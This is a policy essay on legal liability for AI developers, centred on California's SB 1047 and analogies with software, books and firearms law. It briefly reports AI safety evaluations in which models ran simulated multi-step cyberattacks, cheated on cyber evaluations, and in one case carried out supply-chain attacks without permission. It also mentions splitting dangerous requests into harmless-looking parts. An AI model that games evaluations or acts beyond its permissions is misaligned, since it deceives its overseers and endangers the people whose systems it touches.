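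Other critics compared AI to the computer itself. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, the policy writer Dean Ball imagines a law from 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm someone did with a computer. He thinks the computer industry would be worse today under such a law. In Android Central's *California's bizarre proposed AI regulations would make things worse, not better*, Jerry Hildenbrand points out that Apple is not responsible for crimes committed with a MacBook.

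Hildenbrand also writes that AI companies should do their best to prevent illegal uses, but objects to holding them responsible when people get around those efforts. This position is fairly close to the standard of reasonable care in the bill's final text.

### Perfect prevention and reasonable precautions

Howard is right that no maker of a general-purpose tool can rule out every harmful use, but the maker may still owe some precautions. Banks lock their vaults even though they can't prevent every robbery.

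Some makers of general-purpose tools take precautions against misuse. Adobe's image editor Photoshop has refused to process many pictures of banknotes since 2003. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to each page, which can help investigators trace a forgery to the machine that printed it. A determined forger can get around both measures, but Adobe's example still counters the argument that a precaution is pointless unless it always works. It doesn't prove that the law requires such precautions, because Adobe acted at the request of central banks, not under a court order.

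A calculator adds up the weights of ingredients in the same way for a bomb as for a cake, so no change to it would make a bomb less likely. Under the Hand formula, a precaution that doesn't reduce the probability of harm isn't worth taking, however little it costs. A word processor could scan letters for blackmail, but that would mean reading everyone's letters, and the blackmailer could write by hand instead. The makers of these products aren't liable for such misuse because no worthwhile precaution exists. Whether the same is true of an AI developer depends on how well its tests and filters prevent harm, which the comparison can't show.

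Howard had some reason to complain about impossible standards in the draft current when he wrote, as amended on 16 April. To escape most of the bill's duties, a developer had to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. Every developer also had to keep re-examining its safeguards, as reasonably necessary, to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them, and nobody knew how to build safeguards like that. The draft covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, regardless of training cost, so it might eventually have reached developers much smaller than those Howard thought could afford lawyers.

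However, the safeguards needed only to be "reasonable". The same draft required an annual assessment of the risk that the developer's safety protocol would be insufficient, which would have made little sense if the law demanded perfect prevention. A supporters' website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, explained that a developer could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities.

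Howard (2024) developed the argument further in June, in *What policy makers need to know about AI*. He wrote that a model is a list of numbers and a short program for multiplying them, and that it can't hurt anyone until somebody runs it as part of a larger system. Developers can put safeguards and monitoring into the system but not into the numbers, which anyone with a copy can change. If the law required proof of safety before release, he argued, developers could not release any models. He therefore proposed regulating deployed systems but not the release of models.

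This is a better argument than the comparison with a word processor, but it exempts only developers that publish their models. A company that runs its model as a chatbot has deployed a system, and Howard was willing to regulate deployed systems.

He also lists older technologies that people wanted to restrict, including printing, encryption and the internet, and observes that American law mostly responded with narrower rules. One of his own examples, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, bans the sale of tools designed mainly to break copy protection. It also protects websites from claims over their users' uploads only if they remove infringing material when the owner complains. So even software law places some duties on makers and services, as well as on the people who misuse them.

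The final text dropped the words about safeguards that users cannot bypass and required only a yearly re-evaluation. Its main test was reasonable care, so Howard's point about perfect prevention, though true, was no longer an objection to the bill by August. The remaining dispute was whether a developer should owe any precautions against a stranger's crime.

### Four ways to help with an attack

Products also differ in how much they contribute to a crime. Suppose a gang blacks out a region by attacking its power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The gang might use four kinds of software.

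A gang types its plans and some deceptive emails in a word processor. The program corrects the spelling, but every idea comes from the gang, which would have managed nearly as well with pen and paper.

With a browser, the gang finds reports about weaknesses in industrial equipment and downloads an attack program. The gang now has knowledge it lacked before, but other people wrote all of this material and chose to publish it, and the browser's maker only helped the gang get it faster.

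Next, the gang asks an AI model why its attempts keep failing. The model might only repeat a public manual, in which case it has helped no more than a web browser would. But it might also examine the gang's error messages, identify the mistake and write out steps, not found on any web page, that would work against this particular grid.

Finally, the gang gives an agent access to the network and tells it to turn off the power. The agent explores the network, chooses each step and tries another route when one fails. The gang supplied the intention and the access, but may not understand how the attack worked.

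Part (B) of the bill's definition of critical harm covered attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducted or gave precise instructions for. The table applies that test to a covered model that did each of these jobs.

| Job | What the gang gains | Would limb (B) cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Word processor | Neater copies of its own plans | No |
| Web browser | Material that others have published | Usually not, because of the public-information exclusion |
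| Model that answers questions | Possibly knowledge it could not find | Yes, if the instructions were precise and not publicly accessible |
| Agent | Some or all of the work | Yes, if the agent conducted the attack |

Howard's comparison is sound for the first two jobs, and the bill was mostly consistent with his view of them. The comparison is much weaker for the other two. Even there, a "yes" in the table would not by itself have made the developer liable, because the state would also have had to prove a violation.

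Courts would have had trouble distinguishing a model that explains from one that instructs. Ball complained that nearly all AI models could be tricked into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, depending on how a court defined the phrase. Advice to look for out-of-date software is surely too general to qualify, and a working sequence of commands for a named control system is surely precise enough, but most useful answers fall somewhere between. Still, Ball's description made the clause sound broader than it was, because instructions were not a critical harm unless a disastrous attack followed from them.

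Word processors and web browsers have become harder to separate from AI since 2024. Word processors can now draft letters, and some browsers include an agent that fills in forms and buys things. Under SB 1047's final text, a copy of a covered model combined with other software was a covered model derivative, so a developer would still have had duties under the bill if its model reached the public inside a word processor.

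### What models could do in 2024, and what they can do now

When Howard wrote his comment, the agent in this example was mostly imaginary. Three weeks later, in May 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute) published tests of publicly available models on "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver must get past a computer's defences to find hidden text. The models solved simple problems of the kind that high school students attempt but struggled with university-level ones. AISI used 83 public problems of the easier kind but only 12 of the harder kind, so there is less evidence for the second finding.

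Supporters of the bill did not dispute that existing models were fairly harmless. Calvin told Rodriguez that GPT-4 had not greatly increased what bad actors could do. The bill covered larger models, none of which existed yet, and the two sides disagreed about whether to legislate for them in advance. Ball wrote that policy should react to "known facts" and not to guesses about how such an uncertain technology would develop. He conceded that if models became dangerous enough, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest responses. Calvin answered this kind of argument by saying that a legislature that waits for clear evidence will act too late, since even a successful bill takes about a year to pass and longer to implement.

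Some of the evidence is now available. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete tasks requiring more than ten years of human experience.

Such tasks test one skill at a time. To see whether models could link skills, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attacker must complete a chain of 32 steps, which includes surveying the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine.

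Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack.

A long chain makes small differences in reliability matter a great deal. If a model completes each step with probability s, and the steps are independent and equally hard, it finishes all 32 with probability

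s^32

A model that succeeds at 90 percent of steps finishes the chain about 3 percent of the time. At 96.3 percent per step it finishes about 30 percent of the time, and at 98.4 percent about 60 percent. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but the calculation suggests why agents can seem useless for years and then improve abruptly. It also suggests that a developer can't infer much about its next model from the failures of the last one.

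Models improved further within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is more relevant to limb (B) because it includes operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. An attack on an ordinary company's database might not affect critical infrastructure.

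Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. Even a low rate can be dangerous if the attacker can try again. At 30 percent, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. In a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the models a foothold in the network and told them to attack. It concluded that the April version of Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself, but AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

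According to a list of its later posts, AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes high scores harder to interpret. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (which corrupt software that the real target relies on) in simulations without permission, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A word processor that did something comparable, such as sending a letter its user had never asked it to write, would be faulty, and its maker would have little basis for blaming the user.

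By 2026 a browser was no longer a fair comparison for the strongest models, because a browser can't carry out a 32-step attack. None of this proves that a covered model has helped anyone cause a critical harm.

The same results support part of Howard's case. AISI describes these skills as useful to defenders, who need to find the holes in their own networks before criminals do. A filter that refuses every request about breaking into computers would deprive defenders of a valuable tool, and under the Hand formula that loss is part of the burden of the precaution. A developer might reasonably verify that a customer does security work before enabling the most powerful features, whereas a calculator maker has no reason to ask its customers anything.

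### Video recorders and social networks

Film studios sued Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder, because its customers taped films and television programmes. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that selling the recorders did not make Sony liable for its customers' copyright infringement, because the equipment was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most people taped programmes to watch them later, which the court considered lawful.

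Word processors and AI models both pass that test easily. The court limited the protection in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), holding that a company that promotes its product for infringement can be liable even if the product has lawful uses. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), it ruled that an internet provider was not liable merely because it kept serving customers it knew to be infringing. A provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, which can be shown by its encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it.

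The harm in these copyright cases was financial. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which concerned deaths, is closer to the debate over SB 1047. After a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the Islamic State, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal antiterrorism law. They argued that the companies had aided and abetted the attack by letting the group recruit on their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It described the companies' relationship with the group as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", and observed that terrorists could also use mobile phones and email for terrible ends.

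This is probably the best authority for the comparison with email. An AI developer usually knows no more about a particular criminal than Twitter did, so it would rarely be liable for aiding and abetting him. Its lawyer might find it harder to call the developer's role "passive" if the model had coached the attacker through each step.

But aiding and abetting liability requires knowingly taking part in someone else's wrong, whereas negligence is liability for one's own carelessness. Lawful uses are only one consideration in a negligence case. A bulldozer has many lawful uses, but the contractor who left one unlocked in *Richardson v. Ham* still owed the homeowner a duty of care. In *Taamneh*, the court noted that the relatives had identified no duty that required the companies to remove users after discovering what those users were doing. SB 1047 would have created a duty of care by statute,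 so the companies' victory under existing law doesn't show that the legislature would have been wrong to enact one.

### Dangerous books and chatbots

When a model gives instructions instead of acting, it may resemble a book more than a tool. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate what they had picked and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court applying California law held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book were not a product under strict liability law and the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy.

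The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It reasoned that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product. An AI model can resemble both a book and a tool within one conversation, for example by explaining what a power grid is and then writing a program to attack one.

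*Winter* also concerned inaccurate information, whereas SB 1047's supporters worried about information that would be dangerous because it was accurate. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a hired killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man* when he murdered three people. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not bar the victims' families from suing the publisher for aiding and abetting. For the purposes of its motion, the publisher had admitted that it intended criminals to use the book. It later settled.

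Few AI developers would make that admission, and most forbid such uses in their terms of service, so *Rice* helps the bill's supporters less than it first appears. The court even suggested that the First Amendment might sometimes protect a publisher that could merely foresee the misuse of its information, because otherwise people would be afraid to publish useful material. SB 1047 asked developers to guard against foreseeable misuse. If a model's answers are protected speech, a developer could have used this passage to challenge a claim based on instructions its model gave. The challenge would have been weaker if an AI agent had broken into a computer, because breaking in isn't speech, even when it's done by typing.

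In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's answers are speech. A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas it expressed.

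That distinction is harder to apply to third-party misuse. Suppose a chatbot gives a gang instructions for attacking a power grid. The victims' lawyer will call the missing filter a design defect, while the developer's lawyer will attribute the same harm to the ideas in the answer. The ruling also came from a single trial court applying Florida law, and it concerned injury to a user, not a stranger. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

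### Software licences and injured strangers

Ball had another explanation for the success of software. He argued that broad waivers of liability were key to making open-source software possible, and that they protected independent programmers and trillion-dollar companies alike. Free software is typically licensed "as is", with a statement that its authors are not liable for any damage it causes. Ball called SB 1047 a light attack on a foundation of the digital economy.

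Calvin replied to Rodriguez that people misunderstand these licences. He said a disclaimer binds only the developer and the person who accepts the licence, so it can't waive the claims of anyone else the software injures.

Suppose a volunteer publishes a free program for controlling pumps, and a company builds it into a machine that delivers drugs to hospital patients. If an error in the program forces the company to recall its machines, the liability waiver in the program's licence will probably prevent the company from recovering the cost from the volunteer. If the error gives a patient an overdose, the waiver does not bar her claim against the volunteer, because she never agreed to it. She will more likely sue the company, however, and a court might decide that the volunteer owed her no duty under tort law.

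Calvin is right about the law, and Ball is right that people who give software away have rarely had to worry about lawsuits. That is partly because of waivers, but also because most software failures cost money without injuring anyone, and volunteers are seldom worth suing. The bill concerned mass casualties, and a developer that spent $100 million on a model would be worth suing, so the waiver's success with ordinary software is a poor guide to what would happen after a catastrophe.

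SB 1047's ban on shifting liability to customers would have covered only violations of the bill, so a developer could still have disclaimed responsibility for ordinary bugs.

Ball also feared that reasonable care would become strict liability in practice, particularly for open-weight models. He had thought Anthropic's proposed amendments would make liability depend mainly on a developer's safety plan, but the final bill made the plan one factor among several. All the factors concerned the developer's conduct, so a judge who followed the text could not have imposed liability merely because a disaster had happened. Ball's worry makes more sense as a prediction about juries. After an attack that killed thousands of people, a jury might find almost any safety testing done beforehand inadequate, and a developer deciding whether to publish a model would have to consider that risk.

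## Gun makers and laws that shield them

American gun makers have more protection against lawsuits over their customers' crimes than almost any other manufacturers. An opponent of SB 1047 could ask why AI developers, whose products are far less deadly, should have less protection. The answer depends partly on the origin of the gun makers' protection, most of which Congress enacted in 2005, after courts had disagreed for two decades about whether victims could sue.

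### Smith & Wesson, chainsaws and bazookas

Jerry Hildenbrand, whose Android Central column compared AI to a MacBook, also compared it to a gun. Holding Google or Meta responsible for misuse of AI, he wrote, is "just as dense" as holding Smith & Wesson responsible for what people do. He objected to any law that makes a company answer for its customers' use of "legal and beneficial goods". This is a claim about what the law should be, so it isn't wrong just because some existing laws differ.

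Few others seem to have used the comparison. Hildenbrand's column is the clearest published example, and no legislator, company or legal scholar appears to have made it a prominent argument against SB 1047. It would have been a poor argument to use with Newsom, who had signed a law two years earlier that made gun companies easier to sue.

In an online discussion of the bill's first draft, a critic objected that nobody makes chainsaw manufacturers assess the risk that a customer will hurt someone. A defender of the bill replied that selling bazookas is illegal because of that risk. (Strictly, federal law allows sales with registration and government approval for each transfer, but an ordinary shop can't stock bazookas.) The defender argued that the law has no single rule for tools, so somebody has to find out whether a given model is more like a chainsaw or a bazooka. The draft's "significantly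 more difficult" test was one way to do that.

The critic answered that users could split a dangerous task into requests that each look harmless. To catch them, a model would have to work out the purpose of the whole series, which is much harder than refusing one obviously dangerous question. This is a good point about how well precautions work, and a court could have considered it when applying the final text's standard of reasonable care.

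Classing an AI model as either a chainsaw or a bazooka is also too simple, because the same model can be a useful tool in one conversation and a weapon in the next. A bazooka is dangerous as a whole, but a model's developer can try to block the dangerous uses and sell the rest.

The critic also mentioned printers, laser cutters and computer-controlled milling machines, which anyone may sell and which do whatever the user instructs. California legislators have since considered a bill, AB 2047, that would change this for 3-D printers. It would require makers to equip the printers with technology that blocks the printing of guns, and the state's Department of Justice would publish performance standards (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026). The bill is still pending, but it would put a printer maker in much the same position as an AI developer under SB 1047, who would have to guard against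 dangerous uses but could still sell the product for everything else.

### What courts did before 2005

Maryland's highest court went furthest in holding gun makers liable for criminals' use of their guns. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), it held that makers of cheap, poorly made handguns known as "Saturday night specials" were strictly liable to people whom criminals shot with them. The state legislature overturned the rule three years later.

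California's leading case arose from a 1993 mass shooting at an office building in San Francisco. A man killed eight people and wounded six, mostly with two semi-automatic pistols made by a company called Navegar. Survivors and victims' relatives sued the company for negligence, arguing that the pistols had little use except killing people quickly and that Navegar should not have sold them to the general public.

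In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), the California Supreme Court rejected the claim. A 1983 state statute prevented courts from finding a gun defective on the ground that its risks outweighed its benefits, and the court decided that the negligence claim made the same argument. It also found no evidence that Navegar's advertising had influenced the killer.

The court in *Merrill* was applying a statute, so the decision is not a general precedent for exempting makers. The legislature repealed that statute in 2002 and amended the Civil Code to state that the design, distribution and marketing of firearms are not exempt from the duty of ordinary care. By the time Congress acted, gun makers therefore had the same general duty as everyone else under California law.

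*Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) is better support for Hildenbrand, because New York's highest court relied on ordinary tort principles. Relatives of people killed with handguns had sued dozens of manufacturers for careless marketing and distribution, and a federal jury had found 15 of them negligent. The federal appeals court then asked New York's judges whether the manufacturers owed the victims a duty of care at all. The judges unanimously answered no, for three main reasons:

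- the manufacturers had no relationship with the criminals that would have let them control what the criminals did;
- a gun usually passed through a distributor, a dealer and at least one buyer before a criminal got it, so the connection to the victim was remote;
- a duty to everyone whom a gun might injure would have exposed the manufacturers to almost unlimited liability.

The victims had offered general statistics about illegal guns, but the court thought a manufacturer might have a duty if evidence showed that particular dealers supplied a disproportionate share of those guns. The manufacturer could then take the obvious precaution of no longer selling to those dealers.

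Other courts let such cases go forward. In 2003, Indiana's Supreme Court allowed the city of Gary to sue gun makers and dealers for negligence and public nuisance. That year, in *Ileto v. Glock*, a federal appeals court applying California law also allowed a suit over a 1999 shooting in Los Angeles. A white supremacist had wounded people at a Jewish community centre and then killed a postal worker. The victims claimed that Glock had deliberately supplied more guns than lawful buyers wanted, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals.

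### The 2005 Act and its exceptions

Congress ended most of this litigation with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The Act prohibits a "qualified civil liability action" in any state or federal court, according to a later California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The term covers suits against gun makers and sellers for damages, fines, injunctions and other remedies, if the harm came from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of the gun. The Act also applied to suits that victims had already filed. In 2009, the court that had allowed *Ileto* to proceed against Glock held that the Act barred the suit.

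An analysis by the California Legislature counts six exceptions. Three of them matter most for comparison with AI.

A victim can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a product to someone who the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a case from before the Act, a man who had been drinking all day bought a rifle from a K-Mart store and shot his former girlfriend with it, leaving her paralysed. Florida's Supreme Court held that she could sue the store.

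Victims can also sue over a defect in a gun's design or manufacture, but if a criminal deliberately fired the gun, the Act treats the crime as the only cause of the injury. The exception may therefore cover someone hurt when a dropped pistol goes off, but not someone shot by a robber, even if a better safety lock would have stopped the robber from firing.

The third exception has produced the most litigation. It applies when a maker or seller "knowingly violated" a state or federal statute on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm (a cause close enough to count legally). It covers a dealer who falsifies sales records to hide an illegal buyer, for example. Courts have had to decide what else it covers.

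### Sandy Hook, California and Mexico

In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), relatives of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut sued the companies that had made and sold the rifle, which the shooter's mother had bought legally. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected the families' claim that selling a military-style rifle to any civilian was negligent entrustment. The families also argued that the companies had broken the state's unfair trade practices law by advertising the rifle as suitable for aggressive, combat-like missions.

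The court voted four to three to allow the advertising claim. The majority reasoned that the federal exception covered a general law on unfair trade practices because that law applied to the marketing of guns, even though it didn't mention them. The ruling only allowed the families to try to prove their case, and they never had to, because insurers for Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand, settled for $73 million in 2022. KQED's *Bill aims to allow lawsuits against gun manufacturers* reports that a San Diego judge also let survivors of a 2019 synagogue shooting sue Smith & Wesson over its marketing.

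California legislators wrote AB 1594, the firearm industry law that Newsom signed in July 2022, to fit the same exception. It requires gun companies to use reasonable controls to keep guns from traffickers, people who buy on behalf of others, and people who seem likely to hurt someone. It also forbids abnormally dangerous products, though a gun's inherent ability to kill isn't enough to make it abnormally dangerous. Our Weekly's *Attorney General Bonta celebrates signing of AB 1594* (2022) notes that both the Attorney General and individual Californians can sue. Under the law, a third party's criminal misuse does not by itself relieve a company of liability.

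Opponents of the California bill argued that the federal Act only confirmed ordinary law. One of them, quoted in *California approves bill setting stage for bunk lawsuits against gun industry* (2022), said the Act rests on a basic principle of tort law, that people who commit crimes with guns are responsible for the damage. The industry's trade association and 14 companies had already sued over a similar law in New York, but a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in July 2025.

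The US Supreme Court considered the exception a month earlier, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued several American gun makers over weapons that drug cartels used in Mexico. It claimed that the companies knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers, refused to impose controls on those dealers, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members. Mexico argued that the companies had therefore aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales, and so had violated federal gun laws themselves.

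The court unanimously held that the Act barred the suit. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies assisted, and the companies mostly sold to distributors, not to the dealers in question. Failing to police independent dealers did not amount to helping them commit crimes, and a design that appealed to cartel members might also appeal to many law-abiding buyers. The court relied heavily on *Twitter v. Taamneh*. It did not decide whether a maker should have a duty to supervise its dealers. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately to emphasise that Congress had wanted legislatures rather than courts to choose the industry's duties.

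### Protection by statute

Smith & Wesson's protection from liability in 2024 came mainly from a law Congress chose to pass, so it does not show that makers are exempt by default. Hyundai and Kia had no comparable law protecting them when cities sued them over stolen cars, and some of those claims survived for years. The gun industry would have had much less reason to ask Congress for protection if gun makers had been safe under ordinary tort law.

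Congress took a different view of the earlier law, describing the lawsuits in the Act's findings as "without foundation in hundreds of years of the common law". *Hamilton* partly supports that, and most other appeals courts that considered such suits also refused to hold manufacturers liable. But *Kelley* and the Gary and Glock cases went the other way, so the findings overstated how settled the law was. An AI developer could fairly cite *Hamilton* as evidence that a court might find it owed no duty to a terrorist's victims, a gap that SB 1047 would have closed.

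If Congress had passed the same Act with "AI model" in place of "firearm", the law would have narrowed SB 1047 but not necessarily defeated it. A developer that knowingly released a model in breach of SB 1047 would arguably have violated a state statute on the sale of its product, so the Attorney General could have relied on the exception for knowing violations. The law would have protected a developer that was merely careless.

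California's firearm law is tougher than SB 1047 would have been in one respect, because it lets injured people sue when its duties are breached. Only the Attorney General could have sued over breaches of the duties in SB 1047. A Californian legislator could therefore have used the comparison to argue for the bill.

### How closely a model resembles a gun

A handgun used to kill a shopkeeper has worked as designed. It fires the same way at a target, an attacker or a victim, and nobody knows how to build one that fires only when the shot is justified. Removing the harmful use would therefore remove almost all of the gun's value, and that loss is the burden in the Hand formula. For an AI model the burden may be small, at least outside cybersecurity, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent can still draft contracts and correct homework.

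The same difference gives Hildenbrand's side its best argument. If the law shields gun makers, whose products are designed to injure, it seems perverse to punish an AI developer whose product is mostly used for tasks like writing emails. This is convincing if responsibility depends on how dangerous a product is overall, but less so if it depends on whether the maker skipped a worthwhile precaution, because a fairly harmless product may still have a dangerous feature that its maker could cheaply fix.

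Guns do more harm than AI models have done so far, but each buyer can do only limited harm with them. By the California Legislature's count, guns kill an average of 3,160 people and injure 6,843 in the state each year. Those deaths and injuries come from thousands of separate incidents. The deadliest shooting by one person in American history, in Las Vegas in 2017, killed about 60 people, and the gunman spent months collecting weapons beforehand. SB 1047 addressed single attacks on that scale or larger, including some that might kill thousands.

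The number of copies also affects the cost of prevention. If American companies sell 15 million guns a year and a safety device costs $50 per gun, the industry must spend $750 million a year. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can install a $2 million filter once and apply it to every user. The filter might be less reliable than the device, but it needs to prevent far less harm to justify its cost. But every user can exploit a fault in the model's safeguards, whereas a fault in one gun endangers the people near it.

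Gun buyers also face checks that most AI users do not. A licensed dealer must record the buyer's identity and run a background check, and federal law bars people with felony convictions and several other groups from having guns. Many states do not require the check for private sales, though California usually does. When Congress shielded gun makers, the government was already trying to keep guns away from dangerous people. Many chatbots require no more than an email address. SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who might train a covered model, but it did not require developers to check who used the finished model.

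Hildenbrand could correctly reply that buying a hammer doesn't require a background check either. That is sensible because a hammer gives its buyer very little power to hurt many people. If a model gives its user equally little power to do so, neither background checks nor liability would do much good. But if it gives an ordinary person the help needed for a chemical attack, a shield copied from gun law would block lawsuits without adding the background checks that accompany the shield in gun law.

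Finally, gun makers rarely know who ends up buying their guns. They sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, and the courts in *Hamilton* and the Mexican case both based their decisions partly on that distance. The provider of a hosted model deals with its users directly and often stores what they write. In this respect it resembles the K-Mart store more than the company that made the rifle, while an open-weight developer is closer to the rifle's maker.

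A recent case in Florida may show what a provider can learn about a user. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Backing Law That Protects It When AI Causes Mass Deaths* that the state's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Victims claim that the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT partly inspired him, but nobody has established this in court. Even if he revealed something, a provider can store a conversation without understanding it. The store clerk had only one visibly drunk customer to assess, whereas millions of people write about violence in fiction, in anger or out of curiosity, and a provider that treated them all as potential murderers would itself do considerable harm.

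### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have given AI developers a legal shield of their own. Senator Bill Cunningham proposed the bill, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. SB 1047 covered only models that met both thresholds.

The bill borrowed the term "critical harm" but used it to limit liability. It defined the term as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, through either of two routes. One was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other was conduct by a model with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would not have been liable for such a harm if it had not caused it intentionally or recklessly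 and had done three things:

- published a safety and security protocol that summarised its testing, its risk thresholds and its safeguards;
- followed that protocol before releasing the model;
- published a report on the model's risk assessments when it released the model.

The bill set no minimum quality for the protocol, so a developer could have written a weak plan, followed it and kept the shield. Read literally, the bill would also have let a developer promise to monitor its users and stop the day after release, because the condition covered only what the developer did before release. Developers could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's rules or to let a federal agency evaluate their models. They did not have to meet the publication conditions for a new model if they foresaw no material difference in capability or risk from one they had already evaluated.

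The threshold could have let a developer owe less when more people were hurt. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon, and each seriously injured victim could otherwise recover $2 million. If the weapon seriously injures 99 people, the shield doesn't apply and the developer might owe $198 million, but if it injures 100, the developer owes nothing, provided that it met the conditions and was not reckless.

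Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer whose tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent might well be reckless if it released the model unchanged. A developer that chose inadequate tests and never learned of the danger might only be negligent, in which case the shield would protect it. Supporters of SB 1047 wanted the reverse, since the bill made investigating the risks part of reasonable care.

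The table compares the rules on when a maker may have to pay for a customer's crime.

| Law or bill | When the maker may be liable |
|---|---|
| Federal gun law, 2005 | Only under an exception, such as a knowing violation of a statute on sales or marketing |
| California firearm law, 2022 | When it fails to take the precautions the statute requires |
| SB 1047, final text | When it breaches the bill's duties; existing tort claims also remain |
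| Illinois SB 3444 | For critical harms, when it is at least reckless or has not met the conditions for the shield |

The Illinois bill was narrower than the federal gun law, because it protected developers only against claims for very large disasters, and only if they met certain conditions. For those claims it was more generous in one way, since it had no exception for a developer that knowingly broke some other safety statute, unless the violation also made the developer reckless. The bill would not have protected a developer if a gang had used its model's instructions to black out a region, because people would have carried out the attack and the bill did not list cyberattacks. It could have protected the developer if an AI agent had caused the same blackout with no meaningful human intervention and done $1.2 billion of damage.

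OpenAI supported the bill at first. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson praised its approach for reducing serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This slightly overstated the shield, which did not cover reckless developers or smaller harms. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar very low, because intent or recklessness is not the usual standard for companies in highly dangerous activities. Weil, who favours strict liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

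By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the liability safe harbour (reproduced in Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*, from the newsletter Transformer). She said it had backed the bill as a step towards consistent rules on frontier AI, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbour for approval.

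That explanation is hard to accept because SB 3444 did not order any developer to publish a protocol or a report. Publication was a condition of the shield, so a developer that published nothing would have lost the protection without breaking the law. Without the safe harbour, the bill would have contained almost nothing for OpenAI to support. The company may have expected legislators to turn the conditions into duties later, and a reader commenting on Miller's post suggested that the sponsor had started with generous terms to leave room for negotiation.

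The bill did not advance. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), its deadlines were extended four times, and it returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May with no vote. BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later action. A separate audit bill, SB 315, did become law, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

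### Other shields, and proposals to widen liability

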